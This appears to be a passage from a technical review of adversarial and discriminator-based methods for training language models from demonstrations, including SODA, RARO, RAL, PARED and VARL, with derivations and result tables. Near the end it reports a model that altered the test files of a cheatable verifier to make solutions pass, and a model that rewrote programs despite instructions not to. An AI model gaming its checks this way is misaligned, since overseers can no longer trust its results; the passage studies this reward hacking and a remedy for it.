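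SODA uses $\beta=0.1$, so it raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the expert gives A 80% of the time, the original policy 20% and the warmed-up model 50%, the odds in favour of A at the end of training would be $16^{10}$, or about a trillion to one. The policy would equal $p$ only if $\beta$ were 1 and there had been no warm-up. In practice SODA trains for a single pass, which presumably stops it well short of that extreme. It exaggerates the ways in which the expert differs from the original policy, which isn't the same as imitating the expert, though someone who only wants better answers may not mind.

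The formula also helps explain two of SODA's ablations, both on the 3B models. When Chen and colleagues took the bad examples from another model family or from deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers, scores fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. This supports the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes. But scores also fell when they replaced the bad examples with fresh responses partway through training. The Qwen model's score dropped from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they made the switch. They conclude that fresh responses weaken the training signal because those responses are no longer clearly worse than the expert's.

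That probably isn't evidence against a discriminator that follows the policy. If the fresh responses are close to the expert's, the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the loss pulls the policy back to $q_0$, the model after the warm-up. Fresh examples therefore undo progress when $q_0$ stays fixed, as it does in SODA's main method. GAD doesn't have this problem, because its reward disappears when the policy matches the expert, which leaves the policy where it is.

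Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to small models. They expect the method to weaken at around 72 billion parameters, where the policy's own answers approach the expert's in quality and some of those used as bad examples are good. A co-trained discriminator only has to detect a difference between the two, so it doesn't depend on the expert being better. Nobody has yet compared SODA with GAD or with persistent negatives using the same judge and sampling temperature.

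## Learning to reason from reference answers

The small policies that learned from GPT-5-Chat had whole responses to imitate. Developers often have only problems with final answers, or prompts with finished poems, and no record of the reasoning in between. Without that reasoning, likelihood training faces a mathematical obstacle that training with a discriminator avoids.

### Why the likelihood is out of reach

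A reasoning model writes a trace $z$, which is its working, and then an answer $y$. Many traces can end in the same answer, so the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them:

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_z q(z,y\mid x)$$

With traces of a few hundred tokens, this sum has far too many terms to compute. Its gradient is no easier:

$$\nabla\log q(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla\log q(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

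The average is over traces that end in the expert's answer. If the model solves a problem one time in five, we can sample some traces and keep the successful ones. But in practice we can't sample enough traces to find a successful one if the model succeeds one time in a million, or if the answer is one particular forty-line poem.

SFT on reference answers avoids the sum by leaving out the trace altogether. A lower bound is another way out. The logarithm is concave, so

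$$\log q(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log q(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The term in brackets can serve as a reward for a trace, since it measures how probable the expert's answer is after that trace. But the bound can be very loose. Suppose the expert's answer has a probability of 99% after a tenth of the traces and one in a million after the rest. The true log-probability is about −2.3, but the bound is −12.4.

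A discriminator needs samples rather than probabilities. If we sample a trace and an answer and then delete the trace, the answer is an exact sample from $q(y\mid x)$. The discriminator can compare such answers with the expert's without using the traces. Training still affects the trace, because the policy gradient $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log q(z,y\mid x)]$ reinforces every token that led to a good answer.

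A reward that depends only on the answer is the same for sound reasoning and for flawed reasoning that happens to reach the same answer. For a fixed reward $r(x,y)$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $q_0(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The reward factor is the same for every trace $z$ that ends in a given answer $y$, so the best policy keeps those traces in the same proportions as the starting model $q_0$. Training still makes good answers more frequent, along with the traces that tend to produce them.

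### How RARO turns likelihood into a game

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, developed Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their derivation starts from the likelihood. Under the KL penalty, a reward $r$ leads to the distribution $q_r(y\mid x)=q_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$ over answers, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They look for the reward under which $q_r$ gives the expert's answers the highest likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is

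$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\nabla r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_r}[\nabla r(x,y)]\Big)$$

The second average comes from differentiating $\log Z$. We can estimate both averages from samples of answers alone, so we no longer need to sum over traces. Each round of training raises the reward on the expert's answers, lowers it on the policy's, and then retrains the policy. In theory this minimises the forward KL, as SFT does, but between distributions over answers.

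In practice, training uses the current policy in place of $q_r$, because finding $q_r$ would take a full reinforcement learning run after every change to the reward. The reward is the probability $D$ that a discriminator assigns to an answer being the expert's. The discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, is a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. Like the policy, it is trained with GRPO, and it receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

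Rewarding the discriminator for correct verdicts also pushes those verdicts to extremes, an effect left out of the derivation. If an answer has probability $p$ under the expert and $q$ under the policy, a discriminator that labels it "expert" with probability $D$ gets a reward of $pD+q(1-D)$. This is linear in $D$, so the ideal discriminator always chooses "expert" where $p>q$ and never where $p<q$. The policy's reward then takes only two values and measures total variation, which did poorly in Go and colleagues' experiments when the model started close to its target. Cai and colleagues ran into a related problem as the policy neared the expert, when the verdicts became nearly random and the reward became mostly noise.

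Their solution was to show the discriminator both answers to a question, the expert's and the policy's, and let it pick one or declare a tie. The discriminator earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. A tie therefore pays for the discriminator only when its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. (For poetry the discriminator's tie reward was 0.5, at which a tie never beats a guess.)

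Ties are useful in mathematics, where the two answers are often identical. When they differ, the discriminator is instructed to pick the correct answer rather than identify the one the expert wrote. In one published example, it evaluates a double integral from scratch and picks the answer that matches its result. The reward therefore draws on the model's existing knowledge of how to check mathematics, as well as on the demonstrations.

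RARO uses one set of weights for both the policy and the discriminator, and mixes their responses in the same training batch. Half of the discriminator's comparisons come from a replay buffer of all the answers the policy has given since training began, whereas Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 updates. Each training step takes 15% to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a verifier, and RARO also needs more steps.

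### RARO on arithmetic, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which do not reason at length by default. In their version of Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, and the expert is GPT-5. DeepMath contains about 103,000 general mathematics problems. The researchers discarded its worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with reinforcement learning with a verifier in the last column.

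| Task | Policy | Before training | SFT | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The standard errors are between 1.5 and 2 points, so the gap between RARO and training with the verifier on Countdown could be chance. On DeepMath the gap is 7 to 10 points, which is too large to be chance, and it doesn't clearly shrink as the models get larger. RARO achieved a bit more than half of the improvement that training with the verifier did.

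Among the other methods, the lower-bound reward did best on DeepMath but achieved only 2.2% on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were uninformative. Another likely reason is that a Countdown puzzle can have several solutions, while most DeepMath problems have one answer. A trace that finds a different solution from GPT-5's doesn't make GPT-5's expression more probable, so it gets no reward for being correct.

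The trained Countdown policy searches by trial and error. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6 and a target of 24, it makes nineteen failed attempts before it finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Along the way it wrongly labels 36 and 50 "too low", but these mistakes don't affect its score because only the final expression counts. The search needs many tokens. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, below SFT, and 61.3% with 4,096. SFT scored 40.7% at every limit because it answers immediately.

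The discriminator remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7B policy answer each DeepMath problem 16 times, then used the discriminator to pick one answer in a knockout tournament with four verdicts per match. This raised accuracy from about 58% to 68% and took 60 runs of the discriminator per problem.

Poetry is closer to the method's intended use. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and later compared the models' poems with the originals. The 7B RARO model won 25.0% of these comparisons and the SFT model won 5.9%; a perfect imitator would win half. No human readers took part. The discriminator also judged the poems on quality, so the gain may reflect the model's general standards for poetry as much as the work of these particular poets. Training was unstable: the rewards of both sides oscillated, and the one published sample of the discriminator's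 reasoning about poems is barely coherent.

The ablations used the 1.5B model on DeepMath. Without the replay buffer, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. The policy cycled through tricks that the discriminator could no longer detect, until the discriminator declared only ties. The discriminator also declared only ties when it had to answer without reasoning first, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the discriminator judged answers one at a time, 38.6% without the tie option, and 39.4% with separate weights. The drop with separate weights is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that sharing weights helps.

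About 70% of the verdicts in the full method were ties, although the policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Unless the policy did much better on the training problems, many of those ties went to wrong answers, which then earned a reward of 0.6. This may explain part of the gap to the verifier.

### A larger discriminator that scores one answer at a time

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the discriminator is a separate model of any size. It receives the question and a single answer and, without reasoning first, outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to A, or zero if the response is malformed. The discriminator learns from ordinary classification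 labels, so its ideal output is $p/(p+q)$ rather than a yes or no.

When a question has exactly one right answer, the ideal discriminator is a verifier. The expert always gives that answer, so $D$ is zero for every wrong answer and $1/(1+q)$ for the right one, where $q$ is the policy's probability of giving it. GRPO turns any two distinct rewards into the same two advantages, so the policy would receive the same updates as it would from a verifier. The method therefore depends on whether a real discriminator can learn to check answers.

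RAL has an update gate to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy. When the discriminator's recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, usually 75%, training skips its updates for up to 50 steps. On a question with one right answer, even a perfect checker labels the policy's correct answers as the expert's, so its accuracy is $1-q/2$, where $q$ is the probability that the policy answers correctly. A 75% gate would restrict updates to such a checker until the policy was right half the time, which does no harm because a perfect checker needs no further training.

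Bou and colleagues, who work at the company Edison Scientific, used Qwen3 models, which already reason at length. They began with three tasks that have verifiers, and hid the verifiers from RAL:

- In multiplication, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers.
- Countdown-Code requires it to write an arithmetic expression into a small Python program, with GPT-5.5 as the expert.
- In SMILES-to-formula, it reads a molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, and works out how many atoms of each element it contains.

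Another baseline multiplies the discriminator's reward by the verifier's, as VARL does in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). The table gives scores in percent, with the discriminator's size in brackets.

| Task | Policy | SFT | Verifier | Verifier × discriminator | RAL, equal size | RAL, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
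| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| SMILES-to-formula | 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.6 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks, where its leads of one and two points are within the margin of error, and beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines, reasoning that it has to learn its reward during training. The result is good evidence that a discriminator can replace a verifier on such tasks when trained for longer, but not that it can do so with the same amount of training.

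The phrase "reference samples alone" in the title also needs qualifying, because the instructions for two of the discriminators describe what makes an answer good. The multiplication instructions describe the reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown-Code instructions state the rules for a valid solution. These two discriminators only had to learn from examples how to check an answer. The SMILES-to-formula instructions include no such description.

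### What the SFT scores measure

The SFT model scored 0.5% on multiplication, but Bou and colleagues had trained it only on the final products and switched off reasoning when they tested it. The 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore had to write out a product of seven or eight digits with no working. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for reasoning, in which SFT trains on the question, the expert's trace and the answer together. The comparison in both papers is fair for someone who has only answers, but it doesn't show how the adversarial method compares with SFT on good worked solutions.

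On SMILES-to-formula, SFT scored 94.5%, well above every method that reasoned first, so matching the verifier was a low bar. Bou and colleagues suggest that the task needs little explicit reasoning. Training with the verifier worked badly partly because the policy gave few correct answers at the start. When all eight responses to a question are wrong, a verifier gives them the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. A discriminator can still give a formula that is off by one hydrogen a higher score than one that is far off, and RAL produced usable reward differences in many more groups of responses.

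### Capacity

The size of the discriminator was the main variable in these experiments. On Countdown-Code, the policy plateaued or got worse with small discriminators, while a 14B discriminator nearly matched the verifier and a 32B one matched it. Larger discriminators' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely.

The reverse happened in Microsoft's GAD experiments with chat models, where giving a 3B policy a 7B discriminator lowered its score by about a point. The gate may explain the difference, since GAD has nothing to hold back a discriminator that learns too fast. The tasks also differ. A small model can probably recognise GPT-5-Chat's style, so extra capacity adds little, whereas rejecting a wrong product takes some ability to multiply. Even a weak discriminator can reject many wrong products by their last digit or rough size, which may be how the policy reached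 86% with the 0.6B discriminator.

Part of RAL's success may be indirect distillation, since the 32B model that trains the 1.7B policy can already do arithmetic. Bou and colleagues had the 32B model's weights and could have trained the policy directly on its solutions, but they report no such comparison.

### Abstracts without a verifier

The tasks in RAL's remaining experiments have no right answers. In the first, the policy had to write a plausible research abstract without being given a title or subject, and the 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical. Bou and colleagues compared a 14B discriminator that kept learning against a frozen discriminator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In principle, Haiku had the easier task, because it was given a real abstract alongside each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical.

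The policy trained against Haiku earned steadily more reward, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the researchers' definition of biomedicine. With the 14B discriminator, nearly all abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then recovered.

Like the frozen discriminator in the GAD experiment, Haiku couldn't penalize a theme for being overused. A discriminator that keeps learning can, because it trains on every oyster abstract with the label "generated". Still, Haiku also differed from the 14B discriminator in that it had never trained on the reference abstracts and gave a yes-or-no reward instead of a probability.

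In the last experiment, a policy with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only a title. The discriminator had 235 billion parameters, and this time Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer and smoothed the discriminator's weights over time. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and judged which was generated. The fooling rate is how often they were wrong, so perfect imitation would give 50%.

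| Author of the abstract | Five language models fooled | Biomedical researchers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Same policy before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| SFT | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The human result is weak evidence of improvement. The untrained policy already fooled researchers 44% of the time, and RAL's 55% has a margin of error of 9 points either way, so the gain could be small or nil. Language models are much better at spotting generated text, and the rate at which they were fooled rose from almost nothing to 35% with training. The commercial models are a poor comparison because they were only prompted to write plausible abstracts and had not been trained to resemble NIH ones.

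The SFT figure is more informative because an abstract is a complete text, so SFT isn't held back by missing working as it is in arithmetic. SFT trained the same 32B model on the same 20,000 or so abstracts, and language models still picked out its output 96% of the time. This is the best evidence in either paper that the adversarial objective itself helps when the goal is resemblance, although RAL also had a far larger model to learn from and much more compute. A drawback of aiming for resemblance is that the policy is given only the title, so it has to invent any preliminary findings it reports.

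### When the expert's working is available

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) start from datasets that include the expert's traces. They train a discriminator to score every token of a trace and use its logit as the reward. They call the method R-AIRL, but its discriminator lacks AIRL's distinctive feature, which was taking the policy's probabilities as an input.

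The positive examples are the expert's traces and any policy trace that reaches the same final answer. The negative examples are policy traces that reach a different answer, and expert traces into which the researchers inserted errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3B model scored 56% when the labels took the final answers into account and 31% when they didn't.

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers, but comparing the final answer with the expert's is all that a verifier does on GSM8K. When they used that check directly as the reward, it beat R-AIRL by 1 to 5 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

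The SFT baseline was trained on full traces, which makes it a stronger baseline than the answer-only version. R-AIRL with a single score at the end of each trace outperformed it in seven of the nine cases. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 70.1% to 85.8%. Both losses were with Llama 3.1-8B.

Scoring every token was less reliable, and it left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4% on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens. They also average the scores over the trace and give every token the same advantage, which probably made the results worse, because the policy gets the noise of many judgements without learning which step was wrong.

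The token scores are better at locating errors. When the researchers inserted a single error into a correct GSM8K trace, the sharpest drop in the score was within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of errors, swapped operators and altered numbers, so mistakes in a model's own reasoning may be harder to find.

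### Where the designs conflict

RARO fell short of the verifier on DeepMath, while RAL didn't fall short on any of its tasks, but the two were never tested under the same conditions. RAL did trail the verifier when its discriminator was the same size as the policy, by 8 points on multiplication and 14 on Countdown-Code. RARO's discriminator and policy share weights, which saves memory but forces them to be the same size. RARO therefore can't change the discriminator's relative size, which is the change that helped RAL most.

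DeepMath answers are also harder to check, since checking one often means solving the problem, whereas a Countdown expression takes only a few sums. RAL has no results on mathematics that difficult, so a 32B discriminator might leave a gap there too. Training length also favours RAL, because Bou and colleagues let it keep training, while Cai and colleagues matched conditions across methods as far as they could. RAL's policies could already reason, whereas RARO had to elicit search from models that seldom searched unprompted.

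Pairwise scoring helped both RARO and GAD, yet RAL does well without it. One difference between RARO and RAL is how they turn the discriminator's judgment into a reward. RARO samples a verdict, so an answer that the discriminator would accept 60% of the time earns either 1 or 0. RAL uses the 60% directly, which removes that source of noise. Pairwise scoring also gives a small discriminator a second answer for comparison, which a model with 32 billion parameters may not need. Nobody has varied the scoring format while holding discriminator size and reward type fixed.

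Whether the discriminator should reason before giving a verdict is unsettled for similar reasons. RARO's discriminator stopped working without reasoning, but it learned only from a reward for its verdicts and could always fall back on declaring a tie. RAL's discriminator learns from a label on every example and has no tie option.

The sharpest disagreement is over labels. Fanconi and colleagues found that labelling text by its source taught the discriminator to recognise format more than correctness, but RAL uses only source labels. However, RAL's discriminator is never given a reasoning trace. On the tasks with verifiers, it receives a number, formula or expression, which has hardly any style to recognise.

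## Choosing what the discriminator may compare

Stories and chat answers can vary in style far more than numerical answers can. A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's texts and the policy's, including length, formatting and the habits of particular writers. The policy's reward may then depend more on those cues than on the quality of the answer.

### How superficial cues drown out the rest

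Suppose the expert opens 90% of its answers with a one-line summary and the policy opens 10% that way. The expert is right 60% of the time and the policy 50%, and correctness is independent of the summary for both. The ideal logit is then the sum of two terms. A summary adds 2.20 and a missing summary subtracts 2.20, while a right answer adds 0.18 and a wrong one subtracts 0.22. Even a perfect discriminator therefore scores a wrong answer with a summary at 1.97 and a right answer without one at −2.01.

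In theory this does no harm. The policy learns to write summaries, and once it writes them 90% of the time, the retrained discriminator's term for them is zero. Only correctness then separates the two sets. If the policy reaches $q=p$, it matches the expert on every feature, trivial or not.

Real training usually stops well before that, as it did with GAD, so a policy can train on the easy cues for the whole run. A discriminator of limited capacity may also learn only the easy cues. A few thousand demonstrations, often all from one source, don't show which of the expert's habits made the answers good.

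### Changing the samples

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) argued that a discriminator trained to tell GPT-4's answers from a small model's answers mostly learns to recognise GPT-4, for instance by its verbs or formatting. They instead trained the small model on GPT-4's answers with SFT, then gave the discriminator samples from the resulting model in place of GPT-4's answers. Both sets of texts then come from nearly the same network, so they differ mostly in ways that SFT introduced.

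Their prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 generated 42,700 demonstrations for the helpfulness task and 25,600 for the harmlessness task, where its content filter blocked about 40% of the prompts. The policies were the two-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness and GPT-2 for harmlessness.

They tested each discriminator by best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the discriminator picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of harmlessness prompts on which a publicly available reward model scored the chosen response higher than one generated without random sampling.

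| Positive examples | Negative examples | $n=2$ | $n=10$ | $n=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model after SFT | Original model | 59.4 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4 | Original model | 40.1 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | Model after SFT | 39.9 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Response people preferred | Response people rejected | 56.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The discriminators trained with GPT-4's answers as positive examples did worse than random selection. Their picks got steadily worse with more responses to choose from (larger $n$). If the discriminators had only been noisy, increasing $n$ would have made little difference. The features they had learned to recognise in GPT-4's text were associated with more harmful answers in GPT-2's text.

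GPT-4 judged the responses. Those selected by the discriminator trained on the small model's own samples beat the plain SFT model's responses in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 18%. On helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. Against responses selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, they did better on harmlessness (42% to 23%, the rest ties) but worse on helpfulness (32% to 38%). GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

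But this method's objective is no longer to match the expert. The ideal logit between the two sets of samples is $\log(q_{\text{SFT}}/q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the original model, and it contains no information about GPT-4 beyond what the model learned in SFT. The developer has both models, so they can calculate the ratio without a discriminator. When Sun and van der Schaar did this, the win rate at $n=50$ was 83.5%, slightly better than with the discriminator, but it took two to three times the memory.

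Selecting responses with a high ratio exaggerates whatever SFT changed. This works well for harmlessness, where going further in the same direction is usually an improvement. The selected responses scored 2.33 on the public reward model, compared with 1.70 for GPT-4's own responses. It would work badly for length, because a model that had learned to write slightly longer answers would end up writing very long ones.

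The experiment is also weaker evidence against comparing expert and policy directly than the table suggests. Sun and van der Schaar trained each discriminator once and left iterative training to future work because of its cost. GAD uses the type of comparison that failed in their experiment, between GPT-5-Chat's answers and a small model's, and it improves on SFT as long as the discriminator keeps learning.

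### Comparing a short list of features

Another remedy is to keep the expert's texts but let the discriminator compare only a few chosen properties of each response, which a feature map $\phi$ extracts.

The simplest version is PARED, from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). It describes each response by eight numbers: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the shares of five topics that a standard word-count method finds in the text. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. A developer can read all 44 of its weights and its intercept.

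Such a discriminator can detect only differences between the expert's and the policy's averages of those 44 quantities. When all its weights are zero, it outputs ½ for every response, and the gradient of its objective with respect to the weights is half the difference between those averages. The objective is concave, so if the averages agree, no other weights do better. PARED therefore matches averages, in the sense of Swamy and colleagues' moment matching, rather than the whole distributions of even its own features. Suppose the expert writes 400 tokens half the time and 600 the other half, while the policy writes 500 tokens three quarters of the time and 300 or 700 an eighth of the time each. Both have the same average length and average squared length, so the length terms don't distinguish them.

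Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 HH-RLHF prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Wiliński and colleagues trained one discriminator per audience and a single policy whose prompt specifies the audience.

The discriminators were better at telling the expert from a policy than at picking a good response. They scored a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random answer from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. This probability is the AUC, and 50% is chance. But when they chose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, their choice beat a random other candidate in only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which could be due to chance. The candidates were rather similar, so the discriminators had little to choose between.

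Reinforcement learning gave larger gains. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, without ties, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B to the original model.

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | – |
| DPO, with the expert's answers as the preferred ones | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
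| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

PARED on its own did worse than SFT and no better than maximising Gemma's scores. PARED after SFT did best, although it beat DPO by about four points and the confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT alone reached 57.9%, and PARED after SFT reached 65.5%. On Gemma 3-4B, PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, while maximising the two scores reached 75.9%. Learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the scores therefore helped one model and apparently hurt Gemma 3-4B.

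PARED needs no preference labels, but it relies on a model that can already rate helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of what its policies learn presumably comes from that model rather than from the demonstrations.

The win rates are also weak evidence of imitation. A measure of distance between the two feature distributions fell by 69% when training started from the original Qwen model, but it grew when training started after SFT, even though the runs after SFT had higher win rates.

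### A length shortcut

Because the discriminator's weights are readable, Wiliński and colleagues could trace one failure to its weight on length. They had fitted the discriminator to the initial samples and frozen it, and this weight was strongly positive for both audiences. During training after SFT, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning the discriminator nearly always scored the policy's responses as more expert-like than the expert's. Refitting the discriminator on recent responses kept the length near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54.

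They also tried removing length from the list. The table gives win rates against the original model.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Original model | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Eight, with length | After SFT | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Seven, without length | After SFT | 83.7 | 84.6 |

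Refitting hardly mattered once length was removed from the features. For a policy that had not been through SFT, removing length raised the score by 12 points even with refitting, a larger gain than refitting itself produced. Part of that gain may come from the judge, because language-model judges tend to score long answers higher, and without the length feature nothing in the reward keeps responses as short as the expert's. The results come from single training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

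### What a feature map leaves unmatched

A narrow feature map keeps the discriminator from relying on shortcuts, but the policy is not trained to match the expert on anything the map leaves out. Suppose half of all requests are dangerous, and the discriminator receives only a response's length and whether it is a refusal. Suppose also that the expert's and the policy's refusals are equally long, as are their answers. The discriminator then cannot distinguish an expert that refuses only the dangerous requests from a policy that refuses only the safe ones.

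| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Refusals overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | refuses all | answers all | 50% |
| Policy | answers all | refuses all | 50% |

The two distributions of features are identical, so an ideal discriminator outputs ½ for every response. The reward is therefore constant, and training leaves the policy unchanged, even though the policy does the opposite of what the expert does.

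In principle, PARED's discriminator has the same weakness, because it pools responses across prompts and never receives the prompt. Gemma's harmlessness score depends on the prompt, so it would reveal this policy. But none of the eight features would reveal a false statement that Gemma classifies as true.

Behavior that the feature map doesn't capture depends mainly on the starting model. Under a KL penalty, responses to a prompt that have the same features keep the relative probabilities the starting model gave them, just as reasoning traces that end in the same answer do. This is a good reason to begin with SFT, which uses every token of the demonstrations, and to choose features that target what SFT gets wrong.

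A developer also has to choose the features before knowing how the policy will fail. They can deliberately include or exclude a feature they think of, such as length, but they have no protection against a problem they don't think of, such as false citations.

### Adding a verifier's verdict

If a program can check the most important property, the discriminator needn't learn it. VARL, the method of *Right in the Right Way*, multiplies the two signals:

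$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. A failing response gets zero reward however human it looks, so the discriminator trains only on the policy's passing responses and doesn't use capacity on recognising wrong ones. The discriminator also receives the prompt, so it would detect the policy's responses in the refusal example.

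The paper describes correctness as the primary objective under this reward, which is true for a single response but not always for the average. The average reward is the pass rate times the average $D$ among passing responses. A policy that always passes with an average $D$ of 0.1 therefore has a lower average reward (0.10) than one that passes 40% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.5 (0.20). Less accurate policies hardly benefited from this in the experiments, since VARL's accuracy stayed close to that of training on the verifier alone.

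The first experiment, on bug fixing, used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests and their human corrections. The feature map removed only the model's reasoning, so the discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the whole corrected program. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 50% to 65% and kept the model's edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

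In one example, the faulty program used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. The SFT model fixed the first fault and missed the second. The model trained on the verifier alone wrote an entirely new program, which was also wrong. VARL's model fixed both lines and left the rest unchanged.

Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. A discriminator can recognise the size of an edit much more easily than it can tell whether a program is correct. RAL's discriminators did learn to check raw answers, but on simpler problems and often with far larger models.

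### Stories and test tampering

The feature map for stories turns each one into a short description of its plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compares these descriptions rather than the stories themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, writes the descriptions. It also replaces the verifier by judging whether a story is better than the one a person wrote for the same prompt. The data were 25,000 well-rated stories from Reddit, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B.

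VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as a separate judge. Training on Gemini's verdict alone achieved a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones. VARL's discriminator can penalise this kind of overuse, as can RAL's discriminator for research abstracts. SFT lowered the win rate because its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops.

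GPT-5.5 measured similarity to human stories by labelling 15 properties such as genre, tone and pacing. These properties overlap with the descriptions that the discriminator trained on, so the test shows that VARL matches human stories in roughly the features its feature map covers. It doesn't show whether the sentences read like a person's.

When the discriminator received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as the two models adapted to each other, and the policy's reward from the verifier was lower. This happened although the discriminator kept learning, so continual training prevents runaway growth but doesn't guarantee a useful signal. VARL already had several safeguards against instability. It trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the policy started training, skipped the discriminator's updates when its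 accuracy reached 80%, and drew half of the negative examples at random from everything the policy had written so far that passed the verifier.

The last experiment used a verifier that the policy could cheat. In this version of Countdown-Code, the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can make any solution pass by altering the tests. A 3B model trained on this verifier alone edited the tests instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on a verifier that can't be cheated. Tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, ending at 1%, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise altered test files.

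Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them worked about as well for bug fixing but much worse here. If a solution passes through tampering and the discriminator classifies it as model-written with full confidence, its reward is still at least 1 with the sum but almost zero with the product.

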